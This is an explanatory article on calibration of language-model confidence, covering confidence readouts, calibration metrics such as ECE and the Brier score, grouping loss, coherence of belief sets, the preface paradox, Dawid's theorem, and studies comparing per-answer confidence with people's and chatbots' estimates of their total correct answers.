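# Global calibration in language models: when confidence in single claims does not match correctness across many

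## Confidence, calibration and correctness over a set of claims

Much of the text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of claims that may be true or false. Research on calibration examines whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should be true. Most of this work scores claims one by one and averages the results, but readers often rely on many claims together. Someone using a medical summary or literature review that contains a hundred claims needs to know roughly how many are wrong and whether the errors tend to occur together. Global calibration has no settled definition. Here it means that a model's confidences over a whole set of claims agree with how many of those claims are true, and in what combination.

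### Confidence and its readouts

A model's confidence is the probability it gives, explicitly or implicitly, that a claim or answer is correct. Researchers obtain it with methods called readouts, most of which fall into three families.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that requests the model's best guess and a probability between 0 and 1. This works on any model, including commercial ones that return only text, but the numbers are coarse. A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, cites an experiment in which over 75% of the confidences stated on a 0–100 scale were one of just three values.

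A second family of confidence measures uses token probabilities. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to sum to one, and use the largest as the confidence. This is harder with free-form answers, because "Washington" and "George Washington" can be the same answer but split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem with a measure called P(True). They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability of the "True" option as the confidence. This probability was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but quite poorly calibrated without them.

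Confidence can be measured by how often a model's samples agree, which requires neither a stated number nor access to token probabilities. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If 14 of 20 runs give the same answer, its confidence is 0.7. This method takes 20 runs instead of one, and a mistake the model repeats in every run gets a confidence of 1.0. Disagreement can also mislead, since Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote varied programs for the same coding task, all of them correct.

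*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into three groups, with 10 based on tokens, 13 on consistency and 4 on stated confidence. Other methods fall outside this scheme, such as training a second model to predict when the first will be right.

A confidence figure is hard to interpret unless we know how it was measured, because different measures can disagree about the same answer, and even one measure can shift with the wording around the answer. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of fixed answers while changing only the text in front of them. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether stated or token confidence looked better calibrated.

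### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard academic questions, gives the example of 50% accuracy on the questions where the model claims 50% confidence.

No finite test has enough answers at every exact value, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. Let bin *b* hold $n_b$ of the *n* answers, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$ and fraction correct $\mathrm{acc}_b$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by bin size:

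$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\right|$$

The root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE), which *Humanity's Last Exam* reports, squares the gaps first and so punishes large ones more:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\right)^2}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right (75%); it gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, and the RMSCE is about 0.12. Both figures depend on the choice of bins. Some researchers use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each.

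A model can have a low calibration error and still be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model has a calibration error of zero if it always answers wrongly and gives every answer 0% confidence.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This property, called discrimination, is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In the example above, AUROC is only about 0.56 because so many right and wrong answers share the same confidence. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

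*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that a confidence estimator can be perfectly calibrated yet no better than chance at picking out errors. The simulation generated questions of random difficulty, on which half of all answers were correct, and scored an estimator that always returned 0.5. Its ECE was 0.00 and its AUROC was 0.50.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

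$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the true belief is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, applied the score to 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, while the two best scored 0.103. The benchmark's headline finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but these two models are the ones in question, and their scores are the same to three decimal places. The five failures are better evidence that accuracy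 does not bring good confidence with it, since several of those models had reasonable accuracy.

### Belief sets, coherence and two meanings of "global"

All of these measures can be computed without considering how the claims relate to one another. Those relations matter for a belief set, which is a collection of claims, with the model's confidence in each, that is judged as a whole. Examples include the statements in a generated biography and the answers to an exam. A belief set can also include claims about other claims, such as "at least one of these answers is wrong".

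A belief set is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all its confidences. Such a distribution gives each possible situation a weight of zero or more, with the weights summing to one, and the probability of a claim is the total weight of the situations in which it is true. For example, confidences of 0.5 in "she died in Paris" and 0.6 in "she died in France" are coherent, because weights of 0.5 for Paris, 0.1 for the rest of France and 0.4 for everywhere else produce both numbers. They would be coherent even if she had died in Rome, because coherence, unlike calibration, does not depend on which claims are true.

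Philosophers call the demand that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability *probabilism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats as a core norm of rational belief. One traditional argument for it is that someone who bets at incoherent odds can be led into a sure loss. It is less clear whether the norm applies to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not always to a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of words in a body of text. Such a model may have learned from authors who contradict one another, and its incoherent probabilities can then accurately reflect their writing. This distinction matters less to anyone who wants to act on the answers, because at least one probability in an incoherent pair is wrong, whatever the cause.

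The literature also uses "global" for calibration averaged over a whole test rather than within a subgroup. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a classifier with a global ECE of 0.045 but an error of 0.312 on requests about dates and times. This kind of score does not depend on how the claims relate to each other. Below, it is called whole-test calibration, and "global calibration" keeps the meaning given at the start.

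### What a set of confidences implies about the total

One consequence of a belief set needs no information about how its claims are related. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if claim *i* is true and 0 if it is false. If the confidence in claim *i* is $p_i$, the expected value of $Y_i$ is $p_i$, and because expected values add,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\right]=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The expected number of true claims is the sum of the confidences. Independence plays no part in the derivation. Two claims at 0.9 each show why:

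| How the errors are related | Both true | Exactly one true | Neither true | Expected number true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Always occur together | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Never occur together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.8 |

Dependence moves probability between the columns, and the average stays put.

A report with 100 claims, each at 0.95 confidence, implies 95 true claims and 5 errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 100 claims are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 95%, and the chance that all are false is 5%.

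Comparing the sum of a model's confidences with its number of correct answers gives a simple check on its calibration. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the confidences add up to 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6 = 78, and 71 answers were right. Dividing the difference by the number of answers gives 0.07, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibration gap (average confidence minus accuracy). One shortfall of 7 does not prove much, because the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 4 either way if errors were independent, and by more if they were clustered. A fair test therefore needs many sets. The gap can also be zero when overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. The worst-scoring model in *ConfidenceBench* was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without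 having been there.

### The preface paradox

The arithmetic of the 100 claims is relevant to an old puzzle, which Makinson (1965) described in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author says in the preface that this one contains mistakes too. Each of these beliefs, including the one in the preface, seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

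Makinson answered that "it is rational to believe these statements" could mean either that each belief is rational or that the set of beliefs is. The story establishes only that each belief is rational. Makinson tentatively concluded that the author's set of beliefs is not rational, and that the author would have to change some of the beliefs to make the set rational.

Henry Kyburg had already taken a more permissive view in 1961, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. If a probability of 0.99 is enough for belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Kyburg therefore gave up the principle that someone who rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* may always believe their conjunction. *Epistemic Paradoxes* objects that if inconsistent beliefs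 are tolerable, it is unclear why a paradox should ever force anyone to change their mind. One possible reply is that inconsistency is tolerable when spread thinly over a large set of beliefs, but not in a small set.

The conflict disappears when belief is expressed as degrees of confidence, which also show why the number of statements matters. Suppose Makinson's author has a confidence of 0.95 in each of 100 statements and 0.994 in "at least one of these is false". These 101 numbers are coherent because they all follow from a single distribution in which errors are independent. If about five statements prove false, the expected number of errors is also right, and the author has nothing to revise. With only three statements at 0.95, the chance of any error is at most 15%, so near certainty of a mistake would be incoherent. The remaining dispute is about when a high probability amounts to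 plain belief, and measuring a model's confidence does not require settling it.

A language model can therefore reasonably be highly confident in each claim while being nearly certain that at least one is wrong. It would be a mistake for the model to assign a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 largely unrelated claims and also 0.95 to all of them being true.

### Three ways to fail

A model that assigns 0.95 confidence to each of 100 answers implies that about 95 are correct. If only 70 are, its confidence overstates the total by 25. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found this pattern in models from six laboratories, which routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. In one condition, 120 of the 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%. That count alone does not establish miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model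 gets a tenth of its answers at 0.9 confidence wrong. The evidence for miscalibration is the gap between the models' stated confidence and how often they were right.

**Probabilities that cannot all hold.** If we swap the numbers in the earlier example, "she died in Paris" has probability 0.6 and "she died in France" has 0.5. Every death in Paris is a death in France, so no probability distribution can produce this pair, and we can see the mistake without knowing where she died. Liu and colleagues list "mutually impossible high confidence" among the failures researchers have observed when models take part in debates.

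Even when confidence in each claim is calibrated, treating errors as independent can give the wrong probabilities for the whole set. Suppose a model writes ten statements about a chemist, all drawn from one web page. The statements are all true unless the page describes a different person of the same name, in which case they are all false. If the chance of that mix-up is 10%, each statement deserves a confidence of 0.9, and the expected number of true statements is nine. Treating the errors as independent would still give the correct expected number, but it would put the chance that all ten are true at 35%, when it is really 90%, and the chance that all ten are false at almost zero, when it is really 10%.

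## Why a good calibration score can hide inconsistent or locally wrong confidence

A calibration score such as the ECE depends only on how often the answers at each confidence level are right, not on the questions' subject, difficulty or logical relations to one another. A set of confidences can therefore score perfectly and still be useless for identifying errors, miscalibrated on a whole subject, or logically inconsistent.

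### One confidence for every answer

A model that gives every answer the same confidence has no calibration error if that confidence equals its overall accuracy, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the RMSCE is also zero because all the answers fall into a single bin. If the model reports 0.7 for each of 1,000 answers and gets 700 right, its confidence scores even add up to the number of correct answers, but a reader can't tell from them which 300 answers are wrong.

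Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models existed. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a forecaster who always announces the long-term frequency of rain. A year later, DeGroot and Fienberg separated calibration from refinement, a property close to discrimination. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses their distinction to explain how a nearly constant confidence can be calibrated but useless.

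A model that reports 95% almost every time comes close to this case. Its ECE will be excellent on any test where it happens to get 95% of the answers right, and poor on a harder test.

### The choice of test questions

Suppose the model that always outputs a confidence of 0.7 gets 90% of history questions right but only 50% of law questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero. If three quarters of the questions are about history, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0.10, although the model is the same.

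Based on this model's confidence, a lawyer who asks it 20 questions should expect 14 right answers but will get about 10. A historian who asks 20 should also expect 14 but will get about 18. On the mixed test, the shortfall of 4 and the surplus of 4 cancel. One batch of 20 law questions might not expose the problem, because a model that is right half the time still gets 14 or more right in about 6% of such batches. Over ten batches, however, the model's confidence implies 140 right answers, and it gets about 100.

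*I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model's calibration was similar in most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering.

Matta and colleagues also give a more extreme example. If we keep only the questions that a model answered wrongly, accuracy is zero at every confidence level, so any confidence above zero counts as an error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it selects questions by their outcome, and only a model that gave zero confidence to every wrong answer could pass. Selecting by subject is fairer, because a question's subject is known before its answer is marked.

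*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should routinely report calibration, and notes that none of the recent model reports it examined did so. A single calibration score would be an improvement, but readers would also need to know which questions it was based on and how calibration varied among them.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss is the variation in true accuracy among answers that have the same confidence. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated, even if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

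The expected Brier score splits into three parts, one of which is the grouping loss. Let *s* be the confidence in an answer, *c* the accuracy among all answers with that confidence, and *q* the probability that this particular answer is right, given everything known about the question. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

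In the example of history and law, *s* and *c* are both 0.7, so the calibration loss is zero. If the subject is all we know about a question, *q* is 0.9 for history and 0.5 for law. Both differ from 0.7 by 0.2, so the grouping loss is 0.2², or 0.04. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, which brings the Brier score to 0.21. A model that reported 0.9 for history and 0.5 for law would also have zero calibration loss, but its Brier score would be 0.17.

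The size of the grouping loss depends on what is known about the questions. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, with all its errors coming from confusing minutes with hours. Its Brier score of 0.16 looks like unavoidable uncertainty unless we can tell which questions cause the confusion, in which case every error is predictable and the whole 0.16 is grouping loss.

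Nobody can observe *q* directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take the answers at one confidence level, divide them into groups and compare the groups' accuracies. If half the answers at 0.7 are right 60% of the time and the other half 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.01. The true loss may be higher, because accuracy can also vary within each group. To avoid estimating too high, they correct for small groups differing by chance and for bins that combine answers with slightly different confidences.

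Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to study grouping loss in models that generate text. They asked small open models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, when people were born, who founded businesses and who composed pieces of music. They used about 10,000 questions of each type, drawn from YAGO, a database of facts.

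In one test, Mistral-7B gave birth dates for 5,000 people, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration also tended to be better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

Chen and colleagues then applied isotonic regression, a standard correction that replaces each confidence with a value fitted to observed accuracy and never reverses the order of two confidences. The table gives four of their results, with all losses multiplied by 100.

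| Model and questions | Readout | Calibration loss, before → after | Grouping loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, birth dates | Stated | 60.4 → 0.02 | 1.61 → 1.52 |
| Mistral-7B, composers | Stated | 94.66 → 0.04 | 9.55 → 9.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, composers | Agreement | 25.56 → 0.16 | 4.67 → 8.83 |
| Mistral-7B, composers | Agreement | 3.84 → 0.18 | 0.95 → 1.14 |

Before the correction, calibration loss was much larger than grouping loss. Afterwards, calibration loss almost disappeared, while grouping loss was about the same or higher. In a few other cases, grouping loss fell nearly to zero. Grouping loss can rise because isotonic regression sometimes gives two different confidences the same new value, which groups together answers with different accuracies.

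Grouping loss is also an average, so a small group can be badly calibrated without affecting it much. Mistral-7B's estimated grouping loss on birth dates was only 0.21 on the same scale, despite the large differences between nationalities.

Dey and colleagues measured how much information a single confidence figure can leave out. For four small open models, they trained a predictor of correctness that used the models' internal states as well as the probabilities of the possible answers. They then restricted its predictions to a function of the original confidence alone, one that never fell as confidence rose. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, this restriction worsened the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On the science questions of the ARC test, the loss was clear for only one model.

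It can be hard to know which groups to check because badly calibrated questions need not share a subject or any other obvious label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups automatically. Their method learns to place questions near each other if a model is overconfident or underconfident on them to a similar degree. They applied it to 12 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test set. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average. The researchers measured the errors on questions they had not used to find the regions, which makes it less likely that they were fitting noise.

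It is unclear whether larger models have less of this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that the variation increased with model size in several families. However, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, found that grouping loss decreased with size. The results may be compatible because the measures differ. Overconfidence at 0.9 but not at 0.6 raises Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's measure but not the grouping loss. The effect of instruction tuning is also uncertain. Melo and colleagues report that it reduces grouping loss, but an earlier abstract of their paper reported the opposite.

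### Calibrated confidences that contradict each other

Suppose a researcher asks a model for its confidence in 100 claims and, separately, in the negation of each claim. The model gives these answers:

| Pairs | Confidence in the claim | Claims true | Confidence in the negation | Negations true | Sum of the two confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 30 (60%) | 0.4 | 20 (40%) | 1.2 |
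| 50 | 0.8 | 50 (100%) | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0.8 |

Every confidence level is perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 claims at 0.8, 80 are true. Of the 50 negations at 0.4, 20 are true, and none of the negations at 0 is true. But a claim and its negation can't both be true or both be false, so coherent confidences in the two would add up to 1. Here they add up to either 1.2 or 0.8 in every pair.

Calibration over both forms of the question requires only that the sums average 1. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in claim *i*, $r_i$ the confidence in its negation, and $y_i$ the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the confidences are calibrated, their total equals the number of true statements, so

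$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i+r_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i+(1-y_i)\big)=1$$

The sums of 1.2 and 0.8 average 1, so they satisfy this condition. The total is also right, since the confidences in all 200 statements add up to 100 and exactly 100 are true. The mistake shows up when we look only at the first 50 pairs, where the confidences add up to 60 even though 50 pairs always contain exactly 50 true statements.

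A test that uses only one form of each question is even less likely to find a contradiction. If the researcher had asked only about the 100 claims, the model would have had a calibration error of zero whatever its confidence in the negations. It could have given every negation 0.8 as well, so that the confidences in each pair added up to 1.6.

The contradiction in this example depends on grouping loss. The model gives 0.8 both to claims that are always true and to claims that are true 60% of the time, but its confidence in the negation differs between the two kinds. If each confidence equalled the probability given everything known about the claim, the confidences in a claim and its negation would be *q* and 1 − *q*, which add up to 1. A sum of 1.2 means that at least one confidence is wrong. A later section describes experiments in which Matta and colleagues looked for contradictions of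 this general kind in real models.

### Coherent confidences that are wrong

Confidences can also be coherent but poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of 100 claims and 0.1 to each negation, but only half the claims are true. Each pair adds up to 1, so the confidences are coherent. From them we would expect 90 true claims and 10 true negations, but there are 50 of each. The calibration error is 0.4 for both the claims and the negations.

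Adding the two forms together hides the error completely. The confidences in all 200 statements add up to 100, and 100 statements are true. This would happen however wrong the model was, because exactly one of each claim and its negation is true. Checking the total is informative only if the number of true statements is not fixed in advance.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

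Coherence and calibration are nevertheless connected. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian here is a forecaster who starts with one probability distribution over everything that might be observed and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.

Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing what happened on all previous days. Someone else selects a series of test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Among the test days up to day *k*, let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast and $p_k$ the proportion on which it rained. If the selection continues forever, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

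$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0$$

This is because each forecast is the forecaster's expected value for the outcome, given everything known so far. The forecaster therefore expects the next error to be zero on average, whatever happened before, and expects the errors to cancel in the long run. A rule that selects days when the forecast was close to 0.3 gives ordinary calibration, but the forecaster also expects to be calibrated if the rule selects only winter days. The rule cannot use the outcome itself, because it could then select only dry days. This restriction also excludes Matta and colleagues' test on wrong answers alone.

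A forecaster who assigns probability 1 to being calibrated may still be miscalibrated, because that probability comes from the forecaster's own distribution, which may describe the weather poorly. Joseph Kadane made this point in a comment published with Dawid's article. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

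In Dawid's own example, a forecaster assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the day before. After *r* wet days out of *n*, a standard version of this model gives the next day a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose half of all days are wet, but rain follows a wet day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. The forecasts will settle near 0.5 and look well calibrated overall, but on days that follow rain they will be too low by about 0.3.

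Dawid regarded his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it, yet a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when the forecast was 30%. Dawid showed that switching to 20% would be incoherent, even though it seems sensible, because the forecaster already knew that record when arriving at 30%.

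In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved that no coherent distribution stays calibrated whatever happens, as Dawid had suspected. For any forecaster, Oakes constructed a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. The chance might be 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3. Actual weather does not respond to forecasts like this, so the proof rules out a guarantee of calibration but does not imply that calibration is hard to achieve in practice.

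*The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as a standard for judging the probability of any particular event. It proposes a definition that applies to a person's whole body of opinion, under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. Calibration in this sense does not test whether confidence agrees with the facts, so anyone who needs to know how many answers are wrong still has to compare the two.

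Dawid saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users never regarded it as infallible, so they can modify or replace it when its predictions conflict with reality. The same reasoning applies to a language model. But Dawid warned that correcting a forecaster's overall calibration curve does not ensure that the forecaster is calibrated on other selections of cases.

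The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A model that writes a hundred claims in one report usually gets no such feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered forecasts made without feedback on a set of exchangeable events, meaning events whose order doesn't affect their joint probability. In this case, a coherent person expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

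The ten statements about a chemist in the previous section each deserve a confidence of 0.9, but they are either all true or all false. A coherent author therefore knows in advance that the proportion of true statements will not be 90%.

Doubt about one's own calibration has a similar effect. Dawid cites Harrison's (1977) argument that people who are unsure whether their probabilities will match observed frequencies cannot treat any two events as independent. For example, someone might give 0.9 to each of 100 answers because they think their accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 85%. They should expect 90 right answers on average, but learning that the first 20 were all right should make them more confident about the other 80.

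## Confidence in each answer compared with estimates of the total correct

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with an average confidence of 0.8. Its confidences add up to 40, which implies 40 right answers. If we ask the model how many it got right, it might estimate 30, and when we mark the answers we might find 35. Any two of the sum of the item confidences, the set-level estimate and the true total can differ.

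We can compare the model's two figures with each other without an answer key, which we would need to compare either one with the true total. If the expected number of right answers is 40, it can't also be 30. But a person or model asked "how many did you get right?" may give the most likely number, which is not always the expected number. For the ten statements about a chemist that are either all true or all false, the expected number of true statements is nine and the most likely number is ten. Still, the distribution would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap of 10 out of 50.

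### The confidence-frequency effect

Psychologists found such a gap in people decades ago. For *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 were about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. They covered every possible pair of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 people.

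After each answer, the students gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. The table shows the average results as numbers of answers out of 50.

| Questions | Right answers | Total implied by confidence | Students' estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 26.5 (52.9%) | 33.4 (66.7%) | about 25 |
| Randomly drawn cities | 35.9 (71.7%) | 35.4 (70.8%) | about 27 |

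On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident about single answers, but they underestimated the total correct by only about one on average. On the city questions, their confidence in single answers was almost exactly right, but they underestimated the total by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this difference between the two kinds of judgment the confidence-frequency effect.

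The accurate average on general knowledge overstates how well students estimated their totals. Of the 80 students, 44 guessed too low, 35 too high and one exactly right, so individual errors partly cancelled. The estimates also hardly changed between the two kinds of question, although the true total rose by more than nine. A student who always guessed "about half" would have looked accurate only on the general knowledge questions.

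In a second experiment with 97 new students, the estimates varied more with the question set. Students who estimated their total after every 50 answers got 56.8% right on general knowledge and 74.5% on cities, and estimated 52.0% and 63.5%. Their confidence in individual answers was still higher than their estimates on both sets, at 71.0% and 79.2%, even though the researchers had told them that X% of the answers they gave a probability of X% should be right.

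The researchers also asked these students what percentage of their answers at each confidence level were right. For the answers they had rated 100%, 67 of the 97 students gave a figure below 100%. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would be wrong, without knowing which. Unlike Makinson's author, who had 0.95 confidence in each statement, they held incoherent probabilities, because someone who gives every answer a probability of 1 must also give a probability of 1 to all of them being right.

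### Two questions, two reference classes

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that the effect arises because the two questions make people think of different reference classes, the sets of similar cases from which they judge a probability. A person asked which of two German cities is larger thinks of German cities in general and looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top football league. Among large West German cities, when only one of a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

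According to the theory, a person who has learned this from experience picks the city with the team and is 91% confident. That confidence is calibrated over randomly drawn pairs. But quiz writers like questions that catch people out, and if they favour pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the same person will be overconfident.

When people are asked about the total, such as "how many of the last 50 did you get right?", they use a different reference class, earlier tests of the same kind. They know from experience that such tests contain tricky questions, so they expect a lower score. That expectation suits an ordinary quiz but is too pessimistic for questions drawn at random.

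To check that the choice of questions mattered, and not their subject, the researchers picked 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones. The students were about as overconfident on these as on general knowledge. This only weakly supports the theory, because the researchers selected the questions by how often people had answered them correctly. Selecting by outcome, as in Matta and colleagues' test on wrong answers alone, produces overconfidence under almost any theory in which confidence does not follow accuracy perfectly.

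Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that judgments of frequency are biased too. The Konstanz results support this. The students underestimated their total on the city questions by nine answers, a larger error than the seven by which their confidence overstated their total on general knowledge. But Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that underestimate, and had written that their theory does not imply that frequency judgments are more accurate in general. It is harder to determine how much of people's overconfidence comes from the way researchers choose questions.

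The experiment is a reason to collect both confidence in each answer and an estimate of the total correct when measuring a language model. Neither was reliably better, and which one was wrong depended on how the researchers had chosen the questions.

### Chatbots' estimates of their own scores

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and chatbots for their confidence in each answer and an estimate of their total correct, in five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. The models they tested are now old. In the first two tasks, predicting American football results and Oscar winners, the chatbots estimated their totals fairly well. ChatGPT-3.5 picked the winner in 66.4% of football games and estimated 67.1%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 correct Oscar predictions out of nine, and its average estimate was also 6.13.

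In the next two tasks, both games, participants did a short practice round with feedback, predicted their score, played without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. One was a drawing game in which 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. The other was a trivia game in which 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. Each chatbot played the drawing game 30 times and the trivia game 100 times.

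| Task | Participant | Predicted beforehand | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
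| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

In the drawing game, both chatbots estimated their scores less accurately after playing than before. After feedback on five practice sketches, Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of 20 sketches. It recognised about one, then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. People's estimates improved slightly. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots cannot.

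That explanation does not fit every model. In the trivia game, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores. The fifth task had 30 questions about a university whose data were not online. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 19.3 right and afterwards estimated 20.3, while ChatGPT-4o got 16.3 right and estimated 22.9.

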